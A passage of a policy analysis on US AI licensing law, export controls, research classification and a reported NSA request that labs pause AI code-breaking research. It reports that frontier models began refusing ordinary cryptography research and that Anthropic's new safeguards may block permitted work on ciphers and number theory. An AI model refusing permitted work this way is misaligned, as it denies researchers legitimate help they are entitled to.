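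The chemical security programme failed mostly for lack of the right staff. By late 2011, four and a half years after the rule, officials had not approved a single security plan. An internal memorandum cited poor hiring and training, among other problems, and said the office was not ready to inspect sites for compliance. In April 2013, after approvals had begun, federal auditors counted about 3,120 plans awaiting approval. The office expected to approve 30 to 40 a month, so the auditors estimated that clearing the backlog would take another seven to nine years.

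The estimate was too pessimistic. The office simplified its reviews, and two years later the auditors thought it could deal with the remaining 900 or so plans in nine to 12 months. Most of the delay had come from how the office worked, which managers could change without a new rule.

Reviewers also need agreed criteria for judging applications. The tobacco law requires an applicant for a wholly new product to show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". For an e-cigarette, this means weighing the benefit to smokers who might switch against the harm to teenagers who might start. The FDA had published guidance on the evidence it wanted, but it did not publish a binding rule on what applications must contain until October 5, 2021. It authorised its first e-cigarette a week later. By then it had already refused applications for a very large number of flavoured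 products, many of them for lack of evidence that they would benefit adult smokers enough.

A testing office for AI would have similar trouble. Evaluators can test whether a model finds software vulnerabilities, but they still need to decide what score makes it too dangerous to release, and whether a developer's safeguards make up for a high score. Commerce Department staff get practice measuring models through the department's voluntary reviews, but they get little practice refusing to approve them.

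A queue can form even if the office is only slightly too small. Suppose it receives three applications a month and can review two. After a year, 12 applications are waiting, and a developer that applies then will wait six months for its review to begin. If the office then hires enough people to review four a month, it will take another year to clear the backlog. The FDA faced a far larger backlog with e-cigarettes. After it postponed the application deadline to 2022, health groups sued, and a federal court set an earlier one. By the final deadline of September 9, 2020, companies had applied to sell more than six million products.

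There are far fewer developers of leading AI models than sellers of flavoured nicotine liquid, so an AI office would not get millions of applications. The number could still grow quickly if the law treated every update as a new model. The tobacco law does something similar, since any modification can make a product new. If ten developers each released three models a year, the office would have 30 applications to review, or 330 if each model also had ten updates that needed approval. The FRONTIER Act's instruction to define which changes are significant could therefore greatly affect the office's workload.

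A long queue could also create a constitutional problem. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that, if a court treated a model's output as protected speech, a licensing scheme might need clear standards and prompt decisions to be upheld. An office that took two years over each application would have difficulty meeting the requirement for prompt decisions.

Governments have usually dealt with a backlog by letting existing activity continue. Chemical plants operated while their plans awaited review, laboratories got provisional certificates, and e-cigarettes stayed in shops for years because the FDA chose not to enforce the requirement against most of them. This keeps government delays from disrupting an industry, but the scheme then does little to control the products people are already using. Because each new AI model may be more dangerous than those already on sale, lawmakers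 could apply the licence only to new releases. That approach would depend on the licence office being ready on the first day, and the FDA was not ready on the first day for new cigarettes.

### Two delayed AI rules

Two governments have already faced delays with binding rules on AI, though neither rule required a licence to release a model. In the United States, President Biden's October 2023 order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make developers report on their largest training runs. The department began collecting information in January 2024 through a survey under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government gather information about industries important to national defence. It needed to issue a rule to make the reports regular.

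The Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal on September 11, 2024. Each quarter, companies would have had to report any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations that they were conducting or planned to start within six months, along with their safety tests and how they protected model weights. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

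Comments closed on October 11, 2024. Trump rescinded Biden's order 101 days later, on January 20, 2025, and the department never issued a final rule. The immediate cause was the change of administration. The Defense Production Act was still in force, so the new officials could have finished the rule if they had wanted to.

Slow drafting had left the reporting rule vulnerable, however. The proposal appeared 317 days into the 448 between Biden's order and its repeal, and the comment period took only 30 days. A proposal in the spring of 2024 would probably have left time to finish the rule. Finishing it would not have guaranteed its survival, since the new administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule even though it was already final in form. But repealing a finished reporting rule would ordinarily have required another round of notice and comment, whereas officials could abandon a proposal by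 no longer working on it.

The European Union has no Administrative Procedure Act, but it still postponed duties for which its AI Act had set fixed dates. The Act came into force in August 2024. Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness, were to begin on August 2, 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, on August 2, 2027. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

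The main practical reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The act sets general requirements for high-risk systems and leaves European standards bodies to work out how companies can show they meet them. These bodies were due to deliver in April 2025 but fell well behind, so companies would have faced fines for breaking requirements before the standards for meeting them were ready. The European Commission also missed its own deadline of February 2, 2026, for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and several member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the law.

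Political pressure also contributed to the delay. Industry groups had lobbied for a pause, and the commission was under pressure to cut regulation that might leave European companies behind American and Chinese ones. It could have kept the original dates and enforced the rules leniently until the standards were ready. In November 2025 it first proposed starting the duties once standards and other support were available, with the later dates as deadlines. Legislators chose the fixed dates, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless the EU passes another postponement.

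## Whether existing laws allow an agency to license models

No federal law clearly lets an agency require a licence to train an AI model in the United States or to release one to Americans. If one did, the agency could start writing a licensing rule now, without waiting for Congress. The government can license exports of a model's weights and stop American companies from serving certain foreign users. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic worked much like a release licence because Commerce used export law in a way it had never tried before, and parts of the letter's legal basis were weak.

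Whether an agency has a power is separate from how fast it may use that power. ECRA's exemption from the APA lets the Commerce Department control exports without notice and comment, but it does not change what counts as an export. AI standards from NIST would not be binding even after five years of public comment.

### How courts decide whether an agency has a power

The largest obstacle to a domestic licence is the major questions doctrine, which a Supreme Court majority first invoked by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The Obama administration used that phrase to set limits that assumed the industry would generate less electricity from coal and more from gas and renewables. The Court held, six to three, that the agency needed clear authorisation from Congress for such a broad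 power, and that a vague phrase in a rarely used section did not provide it.

The Court gave weight to the economic and political stakes, the novelty of the claimed power, and the fact that Congress had considered similar schemes but not adopted them. All three would count against an agency that claimed an old statute lets it license AI. The industry is enormous, no agency has ever licensed general-purpose software for domestic use, and members of Congress are still debating bills that would create the power.

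Two years later, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had, since 1984, normally accepted any reasonable reading of an unclear statute by the agency in charge of it. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best. They can still give some weight to the agency's view, especially if the agency has held it consistently, and Congress can still expressly leave a choice to the agency.

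Suppose a statute lets Commerce regulate the "transfer" of a technology, and the word could mean either handing over a copy or letting someone use the technology remotely. Before 2024, a court would probably have accepted the wider meaning if Commerce chose it, but today the judge would decide which meaning is correct. If the wider meaning also subjected a whole industry to licensing, the judge would ask whether Congress had clearly chosen it, and would probably find that a word with two plausible meanings was not clear enough.

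The major questions doctrine "appears more tenuous" after the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs by six votes to three, but only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine. They wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes, and that a link to foreign affairs did not exempt the tariffs from it. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation and saw no need for the doctrine. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented, had written in 2025 that the Court had never applied it to national security or foreign policy.

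An agency defending an export control could therefore hope to avoid the doctrine. An agency defending a licence for domestic releases would find that harder because the foreign affairs argument would mostly not apply. Even if it persuaded the justices to drop the doctrine, they could still read the statute in the ordinary way and find nothing in it about releasing models.

Export controls have another advantage in court. *Loper Bright* rests on section 706 of the APA, and ECRA exempts Commerce from that section. A company that thinks Commerce has misread ECRA has to argue that the department acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said such claims rarely succeed. The challenger must show that the agency went entirely outside its powers and broke a specific prohibition in a statute. Commerce could therefore win even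 if its reading of ECRA is not the best one.

### The Export Control Reform Act

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary in a 2021 rule, ECRA directs the president to control exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers. The act defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, so the term excludes sales within the United States. The act also covers US persons' activities connected with a short list of dangers, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military intelligence services.

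Model weights fit the definition of an export well, and Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. A developer exports its weights if it copies them to a data centre in Norway or, under the deemed export rule, if it lets a foreign engineer download them in San Francisco. Serving American customers from American servers is not an export, however dangerous the model is.

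Export licensing is harder to apply to open-weight models. People in every country can download weights that a developer posts on the internet, so an export licence for the weights would amount to a licence to publish them. But BIS's regulations exclude technology and software that the owner has made public without restricting how people pass it on. BIS could narrow this exclusion without a comment period, and it has long made an exception to it for some published encryption software. A developer would then probably argue that publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment.

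ECRA leaves in place the president's separate power to designate items as "defense articles" under the Arms Export Control Act. Putting a model on the munitions list would restrict foreign access more tightly, but that act governs imports and exports, so the listing would not require a licence for domestic release.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 might seem a better source of power because it applies directly to domestic industry. It is still in force, but most of its powers will probably lapse on December 11, 2026, unless Congress acts again. Most of the act was due to expire on September 30. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its draft of a stopgap spending law, alongside extensions of other programmes until December 11. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law on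 September 2 and funds the government until December 11. The administration was still using the act in October, when it put $42 million into a gas pipeline, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them first, as he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). This power is broad, but it concerns supply. The Pentagon could use it to make a developer serve the military before other customers, though it would have much more trouble using it to keep a model off the market.

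Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, which is closer to licensing. Officials might try to use this power to reserve advanced chips for developers who accept oversight. To control distribution in the civilian market, however, the president must find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting that market. Chips might pass this test during a shortage, but a finished model would not, because a developer can copy it at almost no cost and the officials who want to stop its release are not trying to obtain more of it.

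Title III of the Defense Production Act provides loans, purchases and subsidies, which a developer can turn down. Title VII contains the power to collect information that the Biden administration used for its 2024 survey of developers. The government can use that power to require reports on training runs, but not to refuse permission for a run. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) does not list the power among the Act's few permanent sections.

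The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* notes that the 1950 version of the act allowed the president to requisition property, cap prices and wages, and control credit, and that Congress let those powers lapse after the Korean War. This history would make it harder to persuade a court that the remaining titles contain a general power over industry. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the act to 2031 but let the president put federal contracts first only in declared emergencies and disasters.

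### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 explicitly mentions licences. Once the president has declared a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad, he may act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise". He may "regulate" or "prohibit" many kinds of dealings, including exports and transfers, in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

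The tariff ruling left these powers mostly intact as they apply to AI. The Court held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them, but a licence requirement is not a tax. The Court also described the statute's verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". That description would support barring Chinese companies from using American models, but it would weaken the case for requiring a licence to release a model to Americans.

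IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest is also an obstacle to licensing models. A subscription held by a customer in Shanghai meets the requirement, but an American developer's own model, sold to Americans, ordinarily does not. The government could point to foreign shareholders in the developer, but if that were enough, the president could use IEEPA to regulate almost every large American company. A court that applied the major questions doctrine would look for much clearer statutory language before accepting such a broad power.

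IEEPA also has an exception, known as the Berman Amendment, that bars the president from using the act to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. In 2020, federal trial courts in Washington, D.C., and Pennsylvania relied on this exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A chatbot's answers look at least as much like information as TikTok's videos do. But the exception leaves out some material that the government controls for national security under older export laws, so it might not protect answers that contain, for example, working code for a cyber weapon.

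The Harvard Law Review considers two possible templates for using IEEPA and finds that it offers an even weaker legal basis than export law. The first is the Treasury's sanctions on Russia, which already cover some cloud services, but the Treasury has no direct counterpart to an is-informed letter. The second is Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over information technology but mainly targets imports from foreign adversaries, not American exports.

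### The Commerce Department's standards powers

Congress gave NIST a clear mandate to work on AI, but the mandate is for voluntary measures. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to develop a "voluntary risk management framework" and to support voluntary standards. If a model does badly in tests by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an official with other legal powers may decide to act, but the result by itself has no legal effect on the model's release. An agency could also write NIST's standards into its contracts, but those terms would apply only to companies that want to sell to the government.

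### The legal basis of the June 2026 letter

Lutnick cited two provisions in his letter of June 12. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires the Secretary to control exports of "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". He may do so through interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Under subsection (a), several departments take part in identifying a technology. They must weigh how a control would affect the technology's development in the United States and whether it would slow the technology's spread. The process must also "include a notice and comment period".

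On the most natural reading, identification comes before any interim control. An interim control is still useful, because the department may need time to write a permanent rule. If officials finished identifying a technology in March but could not publish a rule until September, a letter could cover those six months. The section's background also suggests that identification matters. Congress had considered letting a committee that reviews foreign investment screen technology deals abroad. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* explains that Congress instead required the export control system to put more effort into identifying emerging technologies.

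The government could reply that letters exist for emergencies and would come too late if they had to wait for a comment period. It could also point to a November 2018 notice in which BIS listed artificial intelligence among 14 categories of technology it might control, and on which it took comments. But in that notice BIS asked the public how to identify the technologies that mattered, and did not identify any itself.

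At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered the House members' question about this process. He said the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about is-informed letters in general, but his answer is a poor defence under section 4817, which requires a process involving several departments.

Lutnick's other provision helps the government more. Under 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR, because of an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence in China, Russia or several other countries. The rule, published in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (2025), does not require a prior comment period,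 and the item need not be on the control list. Because the item need not be listed, the rule weakens Legion LegalTech's argument, reported in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that no export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models. Legion makes that argument in its lawsuit over the letter.

The difficulty is the letter's scope. A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Earlier letters were much narrower. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that the letters BIS sent to Nvidia, as recently as 2025, concerned exports of certain products to China. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported cyber capabilities gave BIS a factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence would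 use them, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement based on that fear.

The government's best answer is the risk of "diversion". An intelligence officer would not open an account in the GRU's name, but he might use a shell company in Canada or a stolen login. Since Anthropic could not reliably check its users, any foreign account could have been used this way. This is a reasonable argument for covering more than a few named organisations. It does not fully explain why the letter restricted access by nationality, because the same officer could use a stolen American login, and the letter still allowed Americans to use the models.

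In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed broadening its military-intelligence controls and adding controls for foreign organisations that support armed forces, in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). It took public comment even though ECRA did not require it to. The February 2025 version of the regulation still had the older, narrower definitions.

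### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both provisions apply only to exports and related transfers. A customer of Fable 5 sends a request and receives an answer, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. If that exchange does not export the model, neither provision supports a ban on foreign customers, even if the model is dangerous.

BIS's own past statements are the best evidence against the government. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider does not transfer the technology or source code. Companies have relied on them widely, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. Harvard Law Review also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the technology. BIS can change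 its position, but a court looking for the best reading would probably give more weight to a position held for 17 years than to one that first appeared in a letter to a single company.

Congress also seems to have doubted that BIS had this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access by foreigners. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. BIS did not have to settle the point in its November 2026 rule on remote access, because the rule controls shipments of physical chips, which are plainly exports.

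The government could argue that using a model gives away part of the technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes recover a program's source code (the version its author wrote) from its object code (the version a computer runs), yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is legally persuasive, though distilling a model may be much easier than recovering source code. A narrower control could also address distillation, since a developer could limit or block customers who send that many requests.

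Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that the model's answers are the exports. The EAR define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some cyber tools are controlled items. An answer containing working attack code might then be an export when a foreign user receives it. This theory could justify controlling dangerous answers. To ban all answers, including help with a tax return, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about in June. Lutnick's letter also required a licence for the models, not their outputs.

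### Published software and informational materials

According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic had a "plausible out" in the exclusion for published software. Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days, but Anthropic had sold access to it without giving anyone the software, so it had not published the software in the ordinary sense.

The exclusion matters more if a court accepts the government's view that letting someone use a model releases its technology. Anthropic then arguably published Fable 5's technology when it released the model to the general public on June 9, and the EAR does not cover published technology. The government could answer that Anthropic restricted what customers did with the model, so it had not made the technology available without restriction. The publication argument would not have applied to Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

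Legion's complaint also relies on IEEPA's exception for informational materials, which Harvard Law Review describes as a limit that the EAR lack. However, section 4817(b)(4) forbids the Secretary to control, under that subsection, any technology "described in section 1702(b)", the part of IEEPA that contains the exception. Lutnick therefore brought the exception into the dispute when he cited section 4817. Section 4817(b)(4) is also the kind of specific prohibition that a challenger needs for an *ultra vires* claim. The government would respond that the exception protects books, films and news, and that a model which writes attack code on request is not informational material.

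### The government's best case

The government would have a stronger legal case if it relied less on section 4817. Section 4813(a)(15) of ECRA separately lets Commerce set up procedures for informing individual persons that they need an export licence. Read together with 744.22, it lets BIS act by private letter on any item subject to the EAR, without first identifying an emerging technology. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the House members asked Lutnick whether he was relying on that section too.

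The export lawyer Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive because export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and officials who fear that a flaw has exposed dangerous capabilities can reasonably stop the export first and settle the technical dispute later. This is a good defence of acting quickly, but it assumes that there is an export to stop, which is the point in doubt.

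A narrower order could have avoided much of the difficulty. ECRA's controls on US persons cover support for foreign military intelligence services, and that support can include providing a service. Commerce could therefore forbid American developers to serve those organisations without showing that hosted access is an export. Such an order would not have restricted the Canadian dentist, and it would not have taken Fable 5 offline for everyone unless Anthropic concluded that it could not comply any other way.

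Under the best reading of the law, the June letter was probably lawful as applied to the models' weights but unlawful as applied to most foreign customers. Legion argued in its lawsuit that the letter went beyond what either ECRA or IEEPA allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce might still have won, since Legion would have had to meet the demanding *ultra vires* standard and judges are reluctant to second-guess officials about military intelligence. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week after Legion sued.

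The control list has had no entry for model weights since November, so BIS would need a new entry or another letter to license their export. Kessler told the House committee that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they decline the voluntary reviews. The table shows how far those tools and other agencies' powers could support a licensing regime.

| Requirement | Closest existing power | Position in December 2026 |
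|---|---|---|
| Licence to send unpublished weights abroad or share them with foreign staff | ECRA | Available now, through a rule or letter |
| Licence to provide services to foreign military intelligence | ECRA's controls on US persons | Available now |
| Compulsory reports on large training runs | Defense Production Act, Title VII | Available while the act is in force, but with no power to refuse a run |
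| Licence for all foreign persons to use a hosted model | ECRA | Contestable; BIS's own opinions point against it |
| Ban on use by nationals of a hostile country | IEEPA, after a declared emergency | Contestable because of the exception for information |
| Licence to publish open weights | ECRA, if BIS narrows its exclusion for published software | Contestable, partly on free speech grounds |
| Licence to release a hosted model to Americans | None | Needs a new law |
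| Licence to train a model in the United States | None | Needs a new law |

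## Whether private AI research can be classified without a new law

Without a new law, the government can make most private AI research secret only if the researchers agree. Its general power to classify covers information it owns, produces or controls. Some statutes reach private work, but they cover nuclear technology, inventions in patent applications, and technology going to foreigners. Risk tiers are easier to introduce because an agency can make safeguards a condition of its grants, but a laboratory that takes no federal money can ignore them.

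### The ordinary classification order

President Obama's Executive Order 13526 (2009) governs the classification of information as "Secret" or "Top Secret". To classify information, an authorized official must find that it fits a listed subject and that disclosing it could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The subjects include cryptology (making and breaking codes) and scientific matters related to national security, so much AI research would fit. But the order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government.

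Suppose a mathematician at an AI company uses its model to find a faster attack on a common cipher. She has no government contract and has seen no government secrets. The NSA cannot classify her result under the order, however dangerous it is. If the company reports the result, officials can classify their own assessment of it, but the company may still publish the result.

Her position could change if her company worked closely with the government. Under the rules for companies with security clearances, officials can classify something a company developed by itself if it draws on classified information the government supplied, or if the government acquires a proprietary interest in it. AI developers could easily meet the first condition. The government measures models' cyber capabilities with a classified process under Executive Order 14409. If a company's cleared staff built on what they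 learned from that process, the government could classify the result.

Where the order applies, an official can classify a document the same day, without public comment. The president could also amend the order to remove the ownership requirement, but this would do little by itself, because the order binds officials and people who have accepted a duty of secrecy, and the mathematician is not an official and has not accepted such a duty.

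Prosecutors would need a criminal statute to punish her for publishing. The most promising is 18 U.S.C. 798, which makes it a crime to publish classified information about the codes and ciphers of the United States. The section defines classified information as anything an agency has designated for limited distribution on national security grounds, and the definition does not mention ownership. Since federal agencies use many of the same ciphers as banks, the government could argue that it may designate her result. A court would probably resist this, because Congress wrote the section to stop leaks of government secrets, and the government's reading would let an agency make it a crime for people to publish their own mathematics.

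### Laws that reach private work

The Atomic Energy Act applies regardless of who owns the information, so a private company's work can also be "born secret." An Australian company privately developed SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium, and in 2001 the Energy Department treated parts of it as restricted data. A new nuclear bomb design worked out by an AI model would also be restricted data, even if nobody at the company understood the design. But a method for training general-purpose models is not nuclear information, even if one of those models could later help to design a bomb.

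Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it every year for as long as the agency thinks necessary. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, but an inventor who discloses the invention risks up to two years in prison.

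Thousands of patent secrecy orders are in force, mostly on inventions the government helped pay for. They would be a poor way to control AI research because the process starts only when someone applies for a patent. A laboratory can keep a training method as a trade secret, or publish it without filing an application. Courts also treat pure mathematics as unpatentable, so a mathematician would have little reason to apply.

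Export controls cover far more AI research, but they restrict only who may receive it. An unpublished technique for breaking encryption can already count as controlled technology, and a company may then need a licence before its staff can share the technique with a foreign colleague. The Bureau of Industry and Security could add a licence requirement by letter in a day. The company's American staff could still discuss the technique with any other American.

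The export regulations also exclude fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must intend to publish and must not have agreed to secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. A university group that plans to post its results is therefore mostly free of the controls, while a company that keeps its methods secret is not. A laboratory that agreed to withhold its findings at the government's request could lose the exclusion for those findings.

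None of these powers requires notice and comment.

| Power | Private AI research it covers | How soon it binds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Work done for the government or based on its secrets | The day an official classifies it | Independent research |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons, nuclear material and energy from it | Immediately, without a decision | Everything else |
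| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | When the inventor receives the order, often months after filing | Anything nobody tries to patent |
| Export controls | Unpublished technology going abroad or to foreign persons | The day of a letter, or days after a rule is finished | Sharing among Americans, and published research |

### The pause on code-breaking research

In December 2026, reports emerged that the NSA had gotten companies to halt some AI research without using any of these powers. The companies have confirmed only part of these reports. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when,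 and restricted access to the findings. They also said they would not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause or a request from the NSA.

In *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI work on cryptography at the NSA's request. Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The New York Times had already reported that the agency was behind the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. VandeHei also reported the request, which he attributed partly to intelligence officials' fear that China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to break encryption.

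Several news organisations therefore agree that there was a request, but the report of the Google pause depends on Reuters' two sources. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the Reuters account for The Next Web and states that the outlet did not verify it, so the article adds no independent support.

According to the same sources, the NSA has shown AI companies proposals for stricter limits. People in the industry would need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, the NSA would see significant findings first, and commercial users would be less able to search for weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or who would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) says the NSA "directed" the companies to limit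 their research, but adds that the NSA's legal authority to impose restrictions is unclear.

On December 8, the NSA pushed back on the accounts of a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) paraphrases the agency as denying that it wanted to slow technological progress and saying that it was working with the laboratories to protect their research and staff from foreign spies. This does not settle whether the NSA asked for a pause. Officials who feared spies could have asked three companies to stop one kind of research without thinking of it as slowing AI.

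### What the NSA could get by agreement

The reported pause is voluntary, so a company that resumed the work would break no law. The government would need a new statute to compel a pause. The NSA sets security requirements for the government's most sensitive computer systems, but this gives it no general power over what private laboratories study.

The government could use contracts to require clearances. If the NSA paid an AI company to search for weaknesses in ciphers, the work would be "produced for" the government, so officials could classify it and require everyone on the project to have a clearance. They could also require staff to agree to submit their writings for review before publication. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer, even though the government did not claim that his book contained classified information.

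Clearing a whole team would be slow, since background investigations often take months. Foreign researchers would be a larger problem because the government ordinarily gives clearances only to citizens. A company that accepted the contract would have to take many of its mathematicians off the project or keep a separate team for unclassified work. The government would need a new law to require clearances for research that the company paid for itself and that used no government secrets.

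The companies could also agree to show the NSA their findings before publishing them, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already reported some voluntarily. The government might be able to require such reporting under the Defense Production Act's power to collect information, if Congress keeps that power in force after December 11. It would have to argue that a mathematical discovery is the kind of industrial information Congress had in mind. Even if a court agreed and the company had to report the discovery, the company could still publish it.

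The limit on commercial users is already partly in place. CBS News' *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption* reports that Anthropic changed its own terms to prohibit using Claude to develop "novel or improved methods to break widely used cryptography". The technical safeguards apply to every customer, including those Anthropic has vetted for cybersecurity work. Anthropic expects them to affect fewer than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus models, but concedes that they may block permitted work on new ciphers, number theory and computational complexity.

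Anthropic could impose this limit within days because its customers use the model under a contract. The government has no comparable power over Americans who use a model inside the United States, though it might restrict some foreign users through export licences. A company's terms have no effect on somebody who runs an open-weight model on her own computers.

The companies have their own reasons to cooperate. They could be blamed if one of their models broke the encryption that banks rely on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government should decide "who sees what when" in this field. The NSA also has reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because it uses their models. Defense One (2026) reports that parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the June export dispute.

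On December 8, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested that the government might reserve some dangerous capabilities, including the ability to break encryption, for public institutions and national laboratories. Congress would have to pass a law much like the Atomic Energy Act to impose that restriction on private developers.

### The case against restricting the research

In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, Castro (2026) opposes the NSA's reported proposals. He argues that if researchers cannot look for weaknesses, companies and the government will keep using flawed ciphers that an adversary may learn to break. One of his examples is the Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. It would have encrypted communications while letting the government hold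 keys to them. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist outside the project, found a serious flaw in the design, and the administration eventually gave up on the chip.

Castro also recalls Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers that encryption keys depend on. The NSA influenced the federal standard that included it, and NIST withdrew the method after leaks in 2013 exposed the NSA's efforts to weaken cryptography. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, and these two jobs can conflict. An agency that saw every new weakness first might be tempted to keep some secret for its own use.

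These examples give outsiders good reason to want independent checks on the NSA, but they are less relevant to the danger that officials reportedly fear now. Blaze could announce the flaw in the Clipper Chip without putting many people at risk because hardly anyone was using it. Publishing an attack on a cipher that protects most of the internet could put many more people at risk, because operators may need years to replace the cipher and a thief could use the attack in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to move their own systems to newer encryption by mid-2027.

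The value of keeping an attack secret depends largely on how soon somebody else would find it. If a Chinese laboratory is six months behind, stopping the American work gains at most six months, and defenders lose the chance to find related weaknesses in that time. Secrecy is much more valuable if the American laboratory is the only place an adversary could get the attack. Delaying publication while the research continues would preserve more of the benefit to defenders than a full pause, though an adversary could still steal the results from the laboratory.

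Grubbs, a cryptographer, worries mostly about academics. He writes that frontier models have begun refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary research that the models would have helped with weeks earlier. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that start-ups and independent researchers won't get. He thinks the restrictions could eventually move the field into secretive laboratories and drive young cryptographers abroad. It is too early to test that prediction, but the refusals show that an understanding between the government and a few companies can restrict people who never agreed to it.

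### The voluntary review of 1981

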